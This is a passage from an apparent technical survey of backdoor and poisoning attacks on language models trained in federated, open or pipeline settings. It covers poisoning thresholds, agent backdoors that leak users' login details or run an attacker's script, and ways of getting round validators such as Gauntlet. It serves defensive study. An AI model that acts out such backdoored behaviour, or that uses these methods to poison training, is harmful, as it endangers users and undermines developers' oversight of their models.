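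Every defence failed once more than half of the participants had poisoned data. When Zhao and colleagues spread the poisoned data evenly across all ten participants, the backdoor's success rate under plain averaging was between 93% and 99.5%. No update stands out in this case because they all contain the same backdoor. An honest majority is therefore not enough if the participants share a contaminated data source.

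Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly the combined update pointed towards the backdoor in each round. The signal rose quickly, peaked and then faded. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on poisoned examples is low, so they produce almost no gradient and the affected participants' updates look like everyone else's. A server that starts checking late may detect nothing unusual even though the backdoor is already in the model. The measurement required knowing which participants had poisoned data, information a real server does not have.

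Results on small image and text models are less favourable. Dao and colleagues found that the median and the trimmed mean could not reliably stop attackers who took part repeatedly. Krum could, but it failed against single-round attacks, where the enlarged updates were closer to each other than the honest ones were. When Krum selects a malicious update, the server applies it without averaging it with the others, and Wang and colleagues found that Krum could make an attack stronger for this reason.

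Robust averaging does not apply between pipeline stages, but checks there show a similar pattern. Dolatabadi and colleagues' checks caught the attacks that raised the loss most and were more likely to miss the weak ones.

### Varied honest data

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that changes kept within the normal variation of honest updates can defeat both Krum and the trimmed mean. Its experiments used small image models and 12 dishonest participants out of 51. The more the honest updates vary, the larger such changes can be. If the four honest values in the example had been −6, 1, 3 and 9, a 10 would hardly have looked suspicious. In Karimireddy and colleagues' formula, doubling the distance between honest updates doubles how far attackers may move the result.

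Varied data also causes some robust rules to discard honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 participants and no attackers, using data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With Krum or the median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits. The model learned only those two because updates from the other eight digits were always outliers. The trimmed mean and the clipping rule did not have this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues warn against using the median or Krum when a few gradients are much larger than the rest, which they say is typical of language tasks.

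This filtering can remove the honest participants who would correct a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that targeted one airline's planes, and divided photographs of those planes between the attacker and ten honest participants. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only when several of the ten honest participants happened to take part in the same round.

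How well robust averaging works therefore depends on what data each participant has. If the organisers give each participant a random part of one public text collection, honest updates should be fairly similar, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Hospitals or phone users with their own private text are much further from meeting the assumption that honest updates are similar.

### A certificate for individual predictions

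*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides a guarantee that does address backdoors. For a given input, the model is guaranteed to give the same answer as it would have if nobody had poisoned the training data, provided the attack was no larger than a stated size. Because the guarantee covers one prediction at a time, a trigger's rarity does not weaken it.

During training, the server averages the updates as usual, scales the model's weights down if their norm exceeds a limit, and adds random noise to every weight. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in the experiments) and takes a majority vote of their predictions for each input. If the attack moved the weights only slightly compared with the noise, the clean and poisoned models produce similar sets of noisy copies, so a clear majority in one set is also a majority in the other. When the vote is too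 close, the system gives no prediction.

The certificate gives the largest change to the training examples, such as the strength of a pixel pattern, that could not have altered the answer. For *R* identical attackers, and with everything else equal,

certified size ∝ σ / (R × r × γ),

where σ is the noise during training, *r* the poisoned share of each attacker's examples and γ the factor by which it enlarges its update. Two attackers instead of one halve the certified size, and so does doubling the enlargement. Honest training after the attack increases it, in line with the fading of backdoors in experiments.

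The proof applies only to convex loss functions and to attackers who all attack in the same single round. Xie and colleagues suggest that it could be extended to repeated attacks. They tested the method on single-layer models that classified digits, letters and loan records, with 20 to 50 participants and usually one attacker. In these tests, their formula accounted for the change to the input but not for the false label the attacker gave it, so the certified sizes are not a complete guarantee against the backdoors used.

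More noise allowed the server to certify larger triggers but reduced the model's accuracy, while the noise added for the final vote had little effect on accuracy. For a large language model, the vote itself would require a lot of computation. With a thousand noisy copies of Covenant-72B, each query would have to run through 72 trillion weights.

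## How little poisoned data a language model needs

A language model can learn a simple backdoor from about 250 poisoned documents, even when it also trains on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. The evidence comes from central training, where one organisation does all the computing and the attacker can only add documents to the data. This finding matters for shared training because almost any participant could supply 250 documents. But more harmful behaviours have needed much more poisoned text, and the number of documents is less informative when participants' updates are averaged.

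### A constant number and a shrinking fraction

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, bringing the total to 72 models.

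The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, since random text is hard to predict. Text was visibly damaged at an increase of 50. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents produced an increase of more than 200 by the end of training, while 100 were too few for the attack to work.

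The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training text was

420,000 / (20 × number of weights).

The poisoned text makes up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, trained at the same ratio of tokens to weights, it would be about 0.00003%. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack needed. Adding more clean text did not weaken the backdoor, probably because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor. Attackers in federated learning had the same advantage when they used rare inputs.

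Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. They varied the total number of training examples, *n*, from 1,000 to 100,000. This curve fitted the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, but the weak effect of *n* is also clear from the results themselves.

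### What gibberish leaves unproved

Writing gibberish is easy to learn, and any user would notice it. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a usable assistant.

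More complex behaviours can have a higher threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to work as an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the model send the user's login details to the attacker once the system date reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often became reliable.

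The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share of the training data, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, although Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also sent the login details on more than 2% of requests that didn't contain the trigger.

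### An agent that runs the attacker's script

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a dangerous behaviour in an agent by poisoning only its pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change the script later without modifying the model again.

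Researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models to act as agents, using only clean data. One trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type in an ordinary request.

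Hu and colleagues' main figure for the largest model is 92.7%, the share of about 1,000 test prompts for which the attacker's command appeared in at least one of 32 runs of the agent. They also reported the average success rate of a single run.

| Weights | File path: any of 32 runs | File path: single run | Rare string: any of 32 runs | Rare string: single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
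| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every run succeeds with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 32 runs is

1 − (1 − p)³².

A behaviour that appears in 2% of runs would then score 48%. The measured scores rise less steeply because some prompts set off the backdoor much more often than others. For a behaviour that appears in 50.9% of runs, the formula gives almost exactly 100%, but about 7% of the prompts never produced the command in 32 attempts.

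Hu and colleagues defend their method because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable for judging whether an attack will ever work. But the right figure for the risk in a single encounter, or for comparison with studies that test each prompt once, is 50.9%. This is an average of three training runs that ranged from 37% to 62%.

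The backdoor was well hidden. Without the trigger, the fully trained agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of runs, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. The result also depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. Another type of document, making up the same share of the text, reached only 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the main type.

### Comparing count and fraction

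In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the results cannot separate the effect of the amount of poisoned text from the effect of its fraction of the training data. They also ran smaller tests, with one training run each. The table compares the smaller tests on the 4-billion-weight model with Souly and colleagues' results. The token counts for the agents are calculated from the reported percentages.

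| Model and behaviour | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Worked |
| 13 billion weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked |
| 4 billion weights, agent, file path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| 4 billion weights, agent, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% in any of 32 runs |
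| 4 billion weights, agent, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% in any of 32 runs |
| 4 billion weights, agent, rare string | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% in any of 32 runs |

The failure with 250 documents contradicts Souly and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens long, against 1,680, and the model saw only about an eighth as much poisoned text. The test with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it used slightly more poisoned text than the gibberish attack. The agent still ran the command in only 0.07% of single runs. In this experiment, an amount of text that reliably teaches a model to write gibberish was far too small to teach an agent to run a particular command reliably.

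A constant count does not explain the agent results well either. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the rate of success in at least one of 32 runs was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoned share fell from 0.07% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest, so the share does not explain the order any better. Chance probably had a large effect, since success rates in three runs of the largest model at 0.1% poison ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The safest reading is that adding clean text protects a model poorly, and that the number of poisoned documents attackers need depends heavily on the behaviour they want to implant.

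### Clean training afterwards

Clean post-training made the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model usable rather than removing it. Before post-training, the file-path trigger worked in 3.8% of single runs, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked in 48.7%. The rate was 48.3% after training on human preferences between pairs of answers, and 50.9% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

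In other experiments, clean training almost eliminated a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues also nearly removed a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, by training the model to answer German questions in English.

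Whether the backdoor survived probably depended on what the clean data taught. In both cases where it disappeared, the later training directly countered the attacker's behaviour by favouring safe answers to harmful requests or English answers to German questions. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught the agent to use a command line but did not train it to avoid the attacker's command when the file path appeared. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) had also found backdoors that survived safety training.

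Clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that earns rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught models to send questions to an attacker-controlled server that returned good answers. The models did this at most 0.2% of the time before the researchers trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others in its group. If the only correct answer in a group of eight uses the server, it gets a training signal of about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4 each. By the end of training, the models used the server for 40–98% of the questions they trained on and 13–30% of new ones.

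This attack works only if the training system allows internet access and the attacker's server stays online. The backdoor must also be strong enough at the start, and the same procedure did not strengthen it in a model trained on a lower share of poisoned examples. Even so, an organisation that tests a model only before reinforcement learning could miss a backdoor that this stage will make common.

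### Attackers at different stages

Sanderson and colleagues also showed that poisoning two stages of training can do more than poisoning either one alone. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no lasting effect if the preference training was clean. Poisoning only the preference pairs, at 1.5%, gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. They treat the combined attack as dividing a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the 0.5% and 1% refer to datasets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned examples was not the same as in the preference-only attack.

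The effect was clearer with a more indirect method of preference training, in which a separate reward model first learns which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data did little by itself, and clean training of this kind suppressed a backdoor from the earlier stage. Poisoning both stages produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the one with 1.7 billion weights.

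These experiments used the same trigger at both stages, as a single attacker or two cooperating attackers would. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, as independent attackers might, the later trigger dominated. Attackers unaware of each other are therefore unlikely to combine their attacks by accident. But one attacker could join a shared pretraining run and later a shared fine-tuning run of the same model, and the organisers of each run would see only one stage of the attack.

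### Poison from a single participant

None of these experiments combined updates from several participants. In a run like DiLoCo, a poisoned document first changes only the attacker's copy of the model, and averaging with the other participants' updates then dilutes that change.

Suppose that the attacker trains its copy all the way to a backdoored model in every round, and that the honest updates neither help nor hinder it. With *k* participants and a plain average, the part of the distance that the shared model still has to cover after *t* rounds is

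(1 − 1/k)ᵗ.

In ten rounds, the shared model covers 74% of the distance with eight participants and about 10% with 100. Honest training could slow this down, and an attacker could speed it up by enlarging its updates.

A model probably also needs more poisoned examples when its training steps are smaller. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in one fine-tuning experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. They also found that a model needed more poisoned examples when these were concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because the number of training steps that include poison matters too. A threshold of 250 documents therefore cannot be assumed to apply to a run that averages updates.

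A participant that chooses its own training text is hardly limited by the number of poisoned documents, because it can use thousands and repeat them in every round. Its main limits are its weight in the average and the number of rounds it can join. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) adds that an attacker in federated learning may not know how the server combines updates. An outsider has to get each document into a web collection and past its filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts the chance that a comment posted on a web page reaches the final training text at 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned documents into that text would take comments on about 190,000 pages.

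The source of the poison also affects how the organisers can detect it. *ProtegoFed* (2026) considers an attacker who takes no part in training and only supplies data that honest participants unknowingly use. Zhao and colleagues found that comparing updates no longer helps if all the participants use that data, so the organisers would have to check the data itself.

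## Covenant-72B: pretraining open to anyone

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion weights that strangers pretrained together over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Lidin and colleagues, who reported the run in March 2026, say it used about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, nearly all from the web. A scoring system was used to select which participants' updates entered the model. It rewarded useful training and limited the influence of any single update, which helps against sabotage but provides little evidence about backdoors.

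Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

### One round of training

All participants start a round with the same weights. Each trains its copy for 30 steps, in a window of about 20 minutes, on text the organisers have assigned to it. As in DiLoCo, the update Δ is the difference between the old weights and the new ones.

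With 32 bits per weight, an update to this model would take up 291 gigabytes, far too much to send over an ordinary connection every 20 minutes. The run therefore used SparseLoCo, a method from Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, which sends only the largest changes. The participant divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest entries in each block. It rounds each of these to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and uses another 12 bits to record the entry's position. This makes the update smaller by a factor of

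(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146,

which leaves about 2 gigabytes.

The participant keeps whatever it did not send in a buffer *e* and adds most of it to the next update:

total = 0.95 × e + Δ

new e = total − the part sent.

Suppose one weight changes by 0.01 in every round, which is too little to make the top 64. The buffer for that weight grows to 0.01, then 0.0195, then about 0.0285, and could reach 0.2 if the participant never sent it. Small changes that always point the same way therefore tend to get sent eventually. This is good for training, but it means the compression can't be relied on to filter out a weak backdoor.

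Compression reduced quality only slightly. In a test with eight participants and a model of 512 million weights, Sarfi and colleagues reached a loss of 2.70 with 17-megabyte updates, while DiLoCo reached 2.76 with 512-megabyte updates.

Each participant uploads its compressed update to its own online storage. The storage address and a key for reading it are on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public shared ledger) that also pays participants in tokens. A validator, a participant that scores the others, selects up to 20 updates. Everyone downloads these, averages them and subtracts the average from the shared weights. Later in the run, when progress slowed, the organisers multiplied the average by 0.65 before it was subtracted. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and 16.9 of these updates entered the model.

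### What the validator measures

The scoring system is called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its first use, which was to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. In each round of that run, the validator tested five participants' updates in detail and averaged the updates of the fifteen participants with the best scores so far. At least ten of the fifteen updates therefore entered the model because of their senders' past scores, without a detailed test in that round.

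The detailed test measures how much an update improves the model. The validator takes a small random sample D of the training text and calculates

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the loss, θ the current weights and β a factor that shrinks the update, because a single participant's update is noisier than the average. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that makes the model worse on this text gets a negative score.

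These scores fluctuate from round to round, even for a participant that trains the same way every time. Comparisons within a round are more reliable, so the validator ranks the participants it has just tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games similar to chess ratings. In a simulation, a participant that trained on twice the usual amount of text soon rated above the others, and one that had fallen three rounds behind rated below them.

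A second test is meant to catch participants who avoid the work by copying someone else's update, or who register twice and send the same update under both names. The validator calculates the loss score once on the text it assigned to the participant and once on other text. The participant gets +1 if its update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the other text, and the validator keeps a running average μ of these results. For a participant who did the assigned work, μ should be clearly positive over time. For one who ignored the assignment, the results are close to coin tosses and μ stays near zero. The overall score is

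μ × long-term rating,

so a copier scores badly however good the copied update is.

There is also a quick check that each participant is training the current version of the model. Participants send two values from each of the model's weight tensors (the tables in which it stores its weights), and the validator compares them with its own copy. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, every shared update moved each weight by the same amount α, up or down, so

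average difference / α

gave a rough count of how many updates a participant had missed. The limit was three. A participant that exceeded it, or uploaded late or in the wrong format, had its μ multiplied by 0.75. Four failures in a row would cut μ to about a third. Covenant-72B also checked synchronisation, but its shared updates did not have a fixed step size, so a difference in weights would not translate as directly into missed updates.

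Finally, the organisers limited the size of updates. In the earlier run they rescaled every update to the same length before averaging. In Covenant-72B they scaled updates relative to the median length in the round, so that an unusually long one could not dominate the average. This removes the enlargement that model replacement depends on and leaves a single participant with roughly an equal share of the average, or 5% when there are 20 updates.

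### Useful updates and hidden behaviour

Because the loss test covers only a small sample of ordinary text, an update can score well and still carry a backdoor with a rare trigger. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 paper that the system might fail to detect some malicious participants, and that a participant could send one harmful update before the validator lowered its score. Their example was an enormous update meant to disrupt training, and rescaling deals with that. They had looked at more sophisticated defences from research on Byzantine participants, but found that many of them needed a lot of computation or slowed training.

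Gauntlet also deliberately gives participants a lot of freedom in how they train. Its designers wanted people to compete by improving their code, settings and hardware, or by training on more text than the minimum. As a result, the organisers don't know exactly how a participant produced its update. Covenant AI, the organisation behind the run, explains in its progress post *Checkpoint-One* that it could only estimate how many tokens participants had processed, because they sent it nothing but updates.

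A stricter system would tell participants exactly what to compute and then repeat some of that computation. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe a network in which a validator secretly picks a random participant and reruns part of its training. They accept that participants then cannot improve the method.

Some features of Covenant-72B should make an attack harder. All participants trained on parts of the same public text collection, which should make an unusual update easier to spot. However, the run did not use Krum, the rule that worked in Zhao and colleagues' test. The updates were also public and timestamped, so if someone found a backdoor later, investigators could try to trace it to a participant, provided the files still existed.

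Nobody appears to have published a backdoor test of the run or of the finished model. The published results cover knowledge, common sense, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor could do well on all of them. The lack of a test is not evidence that the model is either compromised or safe. Outsiders could test it, since Covenant AI has released the final weights and several intermediate versions under an open licence.

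After the open run, the team fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and other material to produce a chat version. This stage was not open to other participants. It could have weakened any existing backdoor, but clean fine-tuning does not do so reliably.

### Twelve million tokens per round

Each participant trained on batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. Over 30 steps this comes to

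192 × 2,048 × 30 = 11,796,480 tokens,

or about 11.8 million per participant per round. The figure fits the reported total reasonably well. With 16.9 participants in an average round and 6,100 rounds in the main phase, it gives 1.2 trillion tokens, against a reported 1.09 trillion. Covenant AI's own estimates include a correction for failed uploads, which may explain part of the gap.

Souly and colleagues used 420,000 poisoned tokens to teach models to write gibberish. That is 3.6% of what one Covenant-72B participant processed in one round, so the amount of text is no obstacle for a dishonest participant.

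It is unclear whether such an attack would work in Covenant-72B. The poison would act on only one of about 17 copies of the model, and averaging would dilute its effect. The poison in the experiments was also spread over the whole of training, whereas a Covenant-72B participant takes only 30 steps before its copy is merged with the others.

Later training also matters, because a backdoor that made a model switch to German slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Participants in Covenant-72B completed 1,700 steps in less than a day, but a dishonest participant could have added more poison in the next round. The largest model in the experiments was also less than a fifth the size of Covenant-72B.

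Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, have tried to calculate how honest work and poisoned work offset each other. In their model, the owner hands each training step to one randomly chosen trainer, who is malicious with probability *p*, and the attacker needs τ malicious steps to install a backdoor. They consider two extremes. If honest steps in between do no damage to the attacker's progress, the expected number of steps until the backdoor is in place is

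τ / p.

If a single honest step wipes the progress out, the attacker needs τ malicious steps in a row, and the expected number is

(1 − p^τ) / ((1 − p) × p^τ).

For *p* = 5% and τ = 5, the first formula gives 100 steps and the second about 3.4 million. The outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly honest training erases a half-finished backdoor. Seddik and colleagues also report that backdoors became much weaker, with no loss of ordinary performance, when the owner could verify 10% of the steps and selected trainers accordingly.

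These results apply to Covenant-72B only indirectly. Its participants worked at the same time and averaged their updates, so honest and malicious work would have mixed in every round instead of alternating. Seddik and colleagues also assume that the owner can reliably verify a step and that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. Gauntlet's loss test is not a reliable way to verify a step, and Covenant AI had announced a target of about 1.2 trillion tokens in advance, so participants could make a fair guess at when training would end.

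### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party registers as several participants to gain more influence. This undermines any defence that relies on an honest majority, because the defender can't tell how many parties are behind the registered names. The severity of the threat depends on what it takes to register each extra name.

Getting an ID in Covenant-72B required no approval or proof of identity. A participant registered on the blockchain, set up online storage and published the key to it. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct IDs whose updates entered the model. They call this a lower limit on the number of participants, since an ID can change hands. But one party can also own several IDs, so there could have been fewer than 70 independent parties.

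The main expense was hardware, because a participant needed at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, to be competitive. The test on assigned text is designed to stop one machine from serving several names with the same update, so each extra name should need roughly its own set of chips. On that assumption, a party that wanted 11 of the 20 places in a round would have needed 88 chips.

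Even one place is a large share by the standards of federated learning, although the exact figure depends on what one counts.

| One attacker with one ID, as a share of | Number | Compromised share |
|---|---|---|
| All IDs that contributed during the run | at least 70 | at most 1.4% |
| Participants submitting updates in an average round | 24.4 | 4.1% |
| Updates that entered the model in an average round | 16.9 | 5.9% |

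The last figure is the most relevant for a round in which the attacker's update is selected. It is almost 600 times the 0.01% of participants that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for model poisoning on phones. An attacker might also recover some of its hardware costs, since the network pays for any update that scores well.

The payment formula discourages people from splitting their hardware among several names. In the 2025 design, a participant's pay is proportional to the square of its lead over the lowest score. If ten chips under one name earn a lead of 10, the pay is proportional to 100. If the same chips work under ten names and each earns a lead of 1, the total is proportional to 10. The formula is a weaker deterrent for someone who cares more about influence than income, because every selected update in that design has the same weight in the average.

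Bittensor also uses stake, meaning tokens that a party deposits and can lose if it behaves dishonestly. Gauntlet requires stake from validators. The validator with the largest stake publishes the list of selected participants and keeps the reference copy of the model, which participants download when they join. Stake makes this position expensive to take over, but its holder has far more power over the model than any ordinary participant. Lidin and colleagues describe the arrangement as a simplification that later versions could decentralise.

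### Approved participants, and larger runs since

Earlier large runs over the internet avoided most of the Sybil problem by admitting only participants whom the organisers had approved. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, was trained this way on up to 14 machines. So was Consilience, with 40 billion weights, although Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche, the network used to train it, as a way for anyone to take part in training. Approval makes it harder to appear under several names and gives the organisers someone to hold responsible. But it doesn't show what is in an update, and an approved participant may turn dishonest or have its machines hacked.

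Several larger projects have followed Covenant-72B, but none of them seems to be a completed pretraining run that was open to anyone.

| Project | Weights | Who could take part | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | 1 trillion tokens |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | Approved participants | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone | 1.1 trillion tokens |
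| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Open participation still planned | 48 chips in five data centres |
| Teutonic-II | 110 billion | Open competition | Starting weights released, untrained |

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run announced so far. However, Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, the developer's own report, lists permissionless participation as something it still intends to demonstrate. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion weights that involved only four machines. Open runs by Pluralis have drawn many more machines, including over 1,700 consumer graphics cards in one run, but that run's model was about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Sarfi and colleagues still described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind.

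Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. It accused Jacob Steeves, who co-founded the network and helped design Gauntlet, of suspending the payments that funded its project. Steeves denied this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

A competition called Teutonic has since taken over Covenant AI's place on the network. It has produced a model with 10 billion weights, which Dendrite Holdings describes in *Teutonic-I 10B*, and greyAll has published the random starting weights for a much larger one in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* explains that participants now submit whole models instead of updates to be averaged. Validators measure each model's loss on 10,000 samples, and the model with the lowest loss becomes the new champion. Each participant in Covenant-72B contributed about a twentieth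 of the averaged result, but a Teutonic winner supplies the whole model, so no honest updates from the same round would dilute a backdoor in it.

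## Pipeline training: a backdoor from one stage of the model

In a simple pipeline, one participant alone trains all the weights of its stage, and those weights go into the finished model unchanged, whereas averaging combines several participants' updates in every weight. Ersoy and colleagues showed in April 2026 that a participant who controls one stage can plant a backdoor in the whole model, even from a middle stage that handles no text. Their experiment had one worker per stage and no defence. Larger runs such as Pluralis-8B assign many workers to each stage, which should make the attack harder, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

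### What the holder of a middle stage controls

In a pipeline of four participants, the first receives the text and the last predicts the next token. The two in between receive only activations, which they cannot directly read as words. In Pluralis-8B, the activations for each token were a list of 5,120 numbers before compression.

The middle participants still have complete control over their own layers. In the backward pass, the second participant receives gradients from the third and uses them to calculate how to change its weights. Both the calculation and the weights stay on its machine. It is supposed to apply the calculated change, but it could apply a different one. The others would see only the activations its layers produce afterwards, which they expect to change anyway as the model learns.

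A trigger word can affect a middle stage that never receives the text, because activations depend on the words in the prompt. An unusual word leaves a pattern in the activations, and the stage's layers can learn to respond to it. An attacker with a copy of the model can train those layers to do this before the run starts. Copies are easy to get in fine-tuning because the starting point is usually a published model. The attacker can run all four stages on its own computer, write prompts containing the trigger and read the answers.

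### Sabotage and duplicated layers

The first published attack on a pipeline sabotaged training. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion weights on pipelines of six machines with one malicious stage. That stage either flipped the sign of every activation it sent forward or sent random noise backward in place of gradients. They assumed that the first and last stages were honest because these belong to the data's owner.

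At an attack rate of 70%, flipped signs raised the perplexity of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 40 to about 2,500 on Wikipedia text, and noise raised it to about 790. At 30%, the results were erratic, and some attacked models did better than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues think the clean models had trained for too long and overfitted, meaning that they had learned the details of their training text too closely.

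Anyone monitoring the loss would notice the stronger attacks but would not know which stage was responsible. Lu and colleagues point out that most organisers can afford only one pipeline, so a stage that receives a message has nothing to compare it with. It processes a bad message and passes on the result, and by the last stage the error could have come from any stage.

Their defence creates the missing comparison by having each stage repeat the previous stage's work, using a copy of that stage's layers. Stage 4, for instance, receives both the input and the output of stage 3, runs the input through its copy of stage 3's layers, and checks that it gets the same output. Stage 3 could misreport its input, so stage 2 also sends its output directly to stage 4.

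If the check fails, either stage 3 has cheated or stage 4 has raised a false alarm. A trusted server that relays all messages cannot tell which of the two is at fault, so the system skips both stages for that training step. Models trained this way under attack had lower perplexity than clean models trained without the defence (19 compared with 35 in one case). Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping layers reduced overfitting. The comparison shows that the defence stopped the sabotage, but judging how much skipping stages harms the model would require a better-trained clean model. The 100% detection rate comes from a logical argument, which the researchers did not test separately.

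Duplication about doubles every participant's work, a serious drawback in a run meant to pool scarce hardware. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the speed of one system at 12,966 tokens per second without duplication and 6,483 with it.

Duplication might also catch a backdoor, depending on how the copy gets its weights. If stage 4 trains its copy of stage 3 independently, from the same starting weights and on the same data, a secret change to the original should cause a mismatch. But if stage 4 receives the new weights from stage 3, its copy contains the same change and the outputs agree. Lu and colleagues require the two versions to remain identical, but they tested duplication only against sabotage. They predicted that a dishonest stage could also plant backdoors, since other researchers had already done so without the original training data.

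### A change prepared in advance

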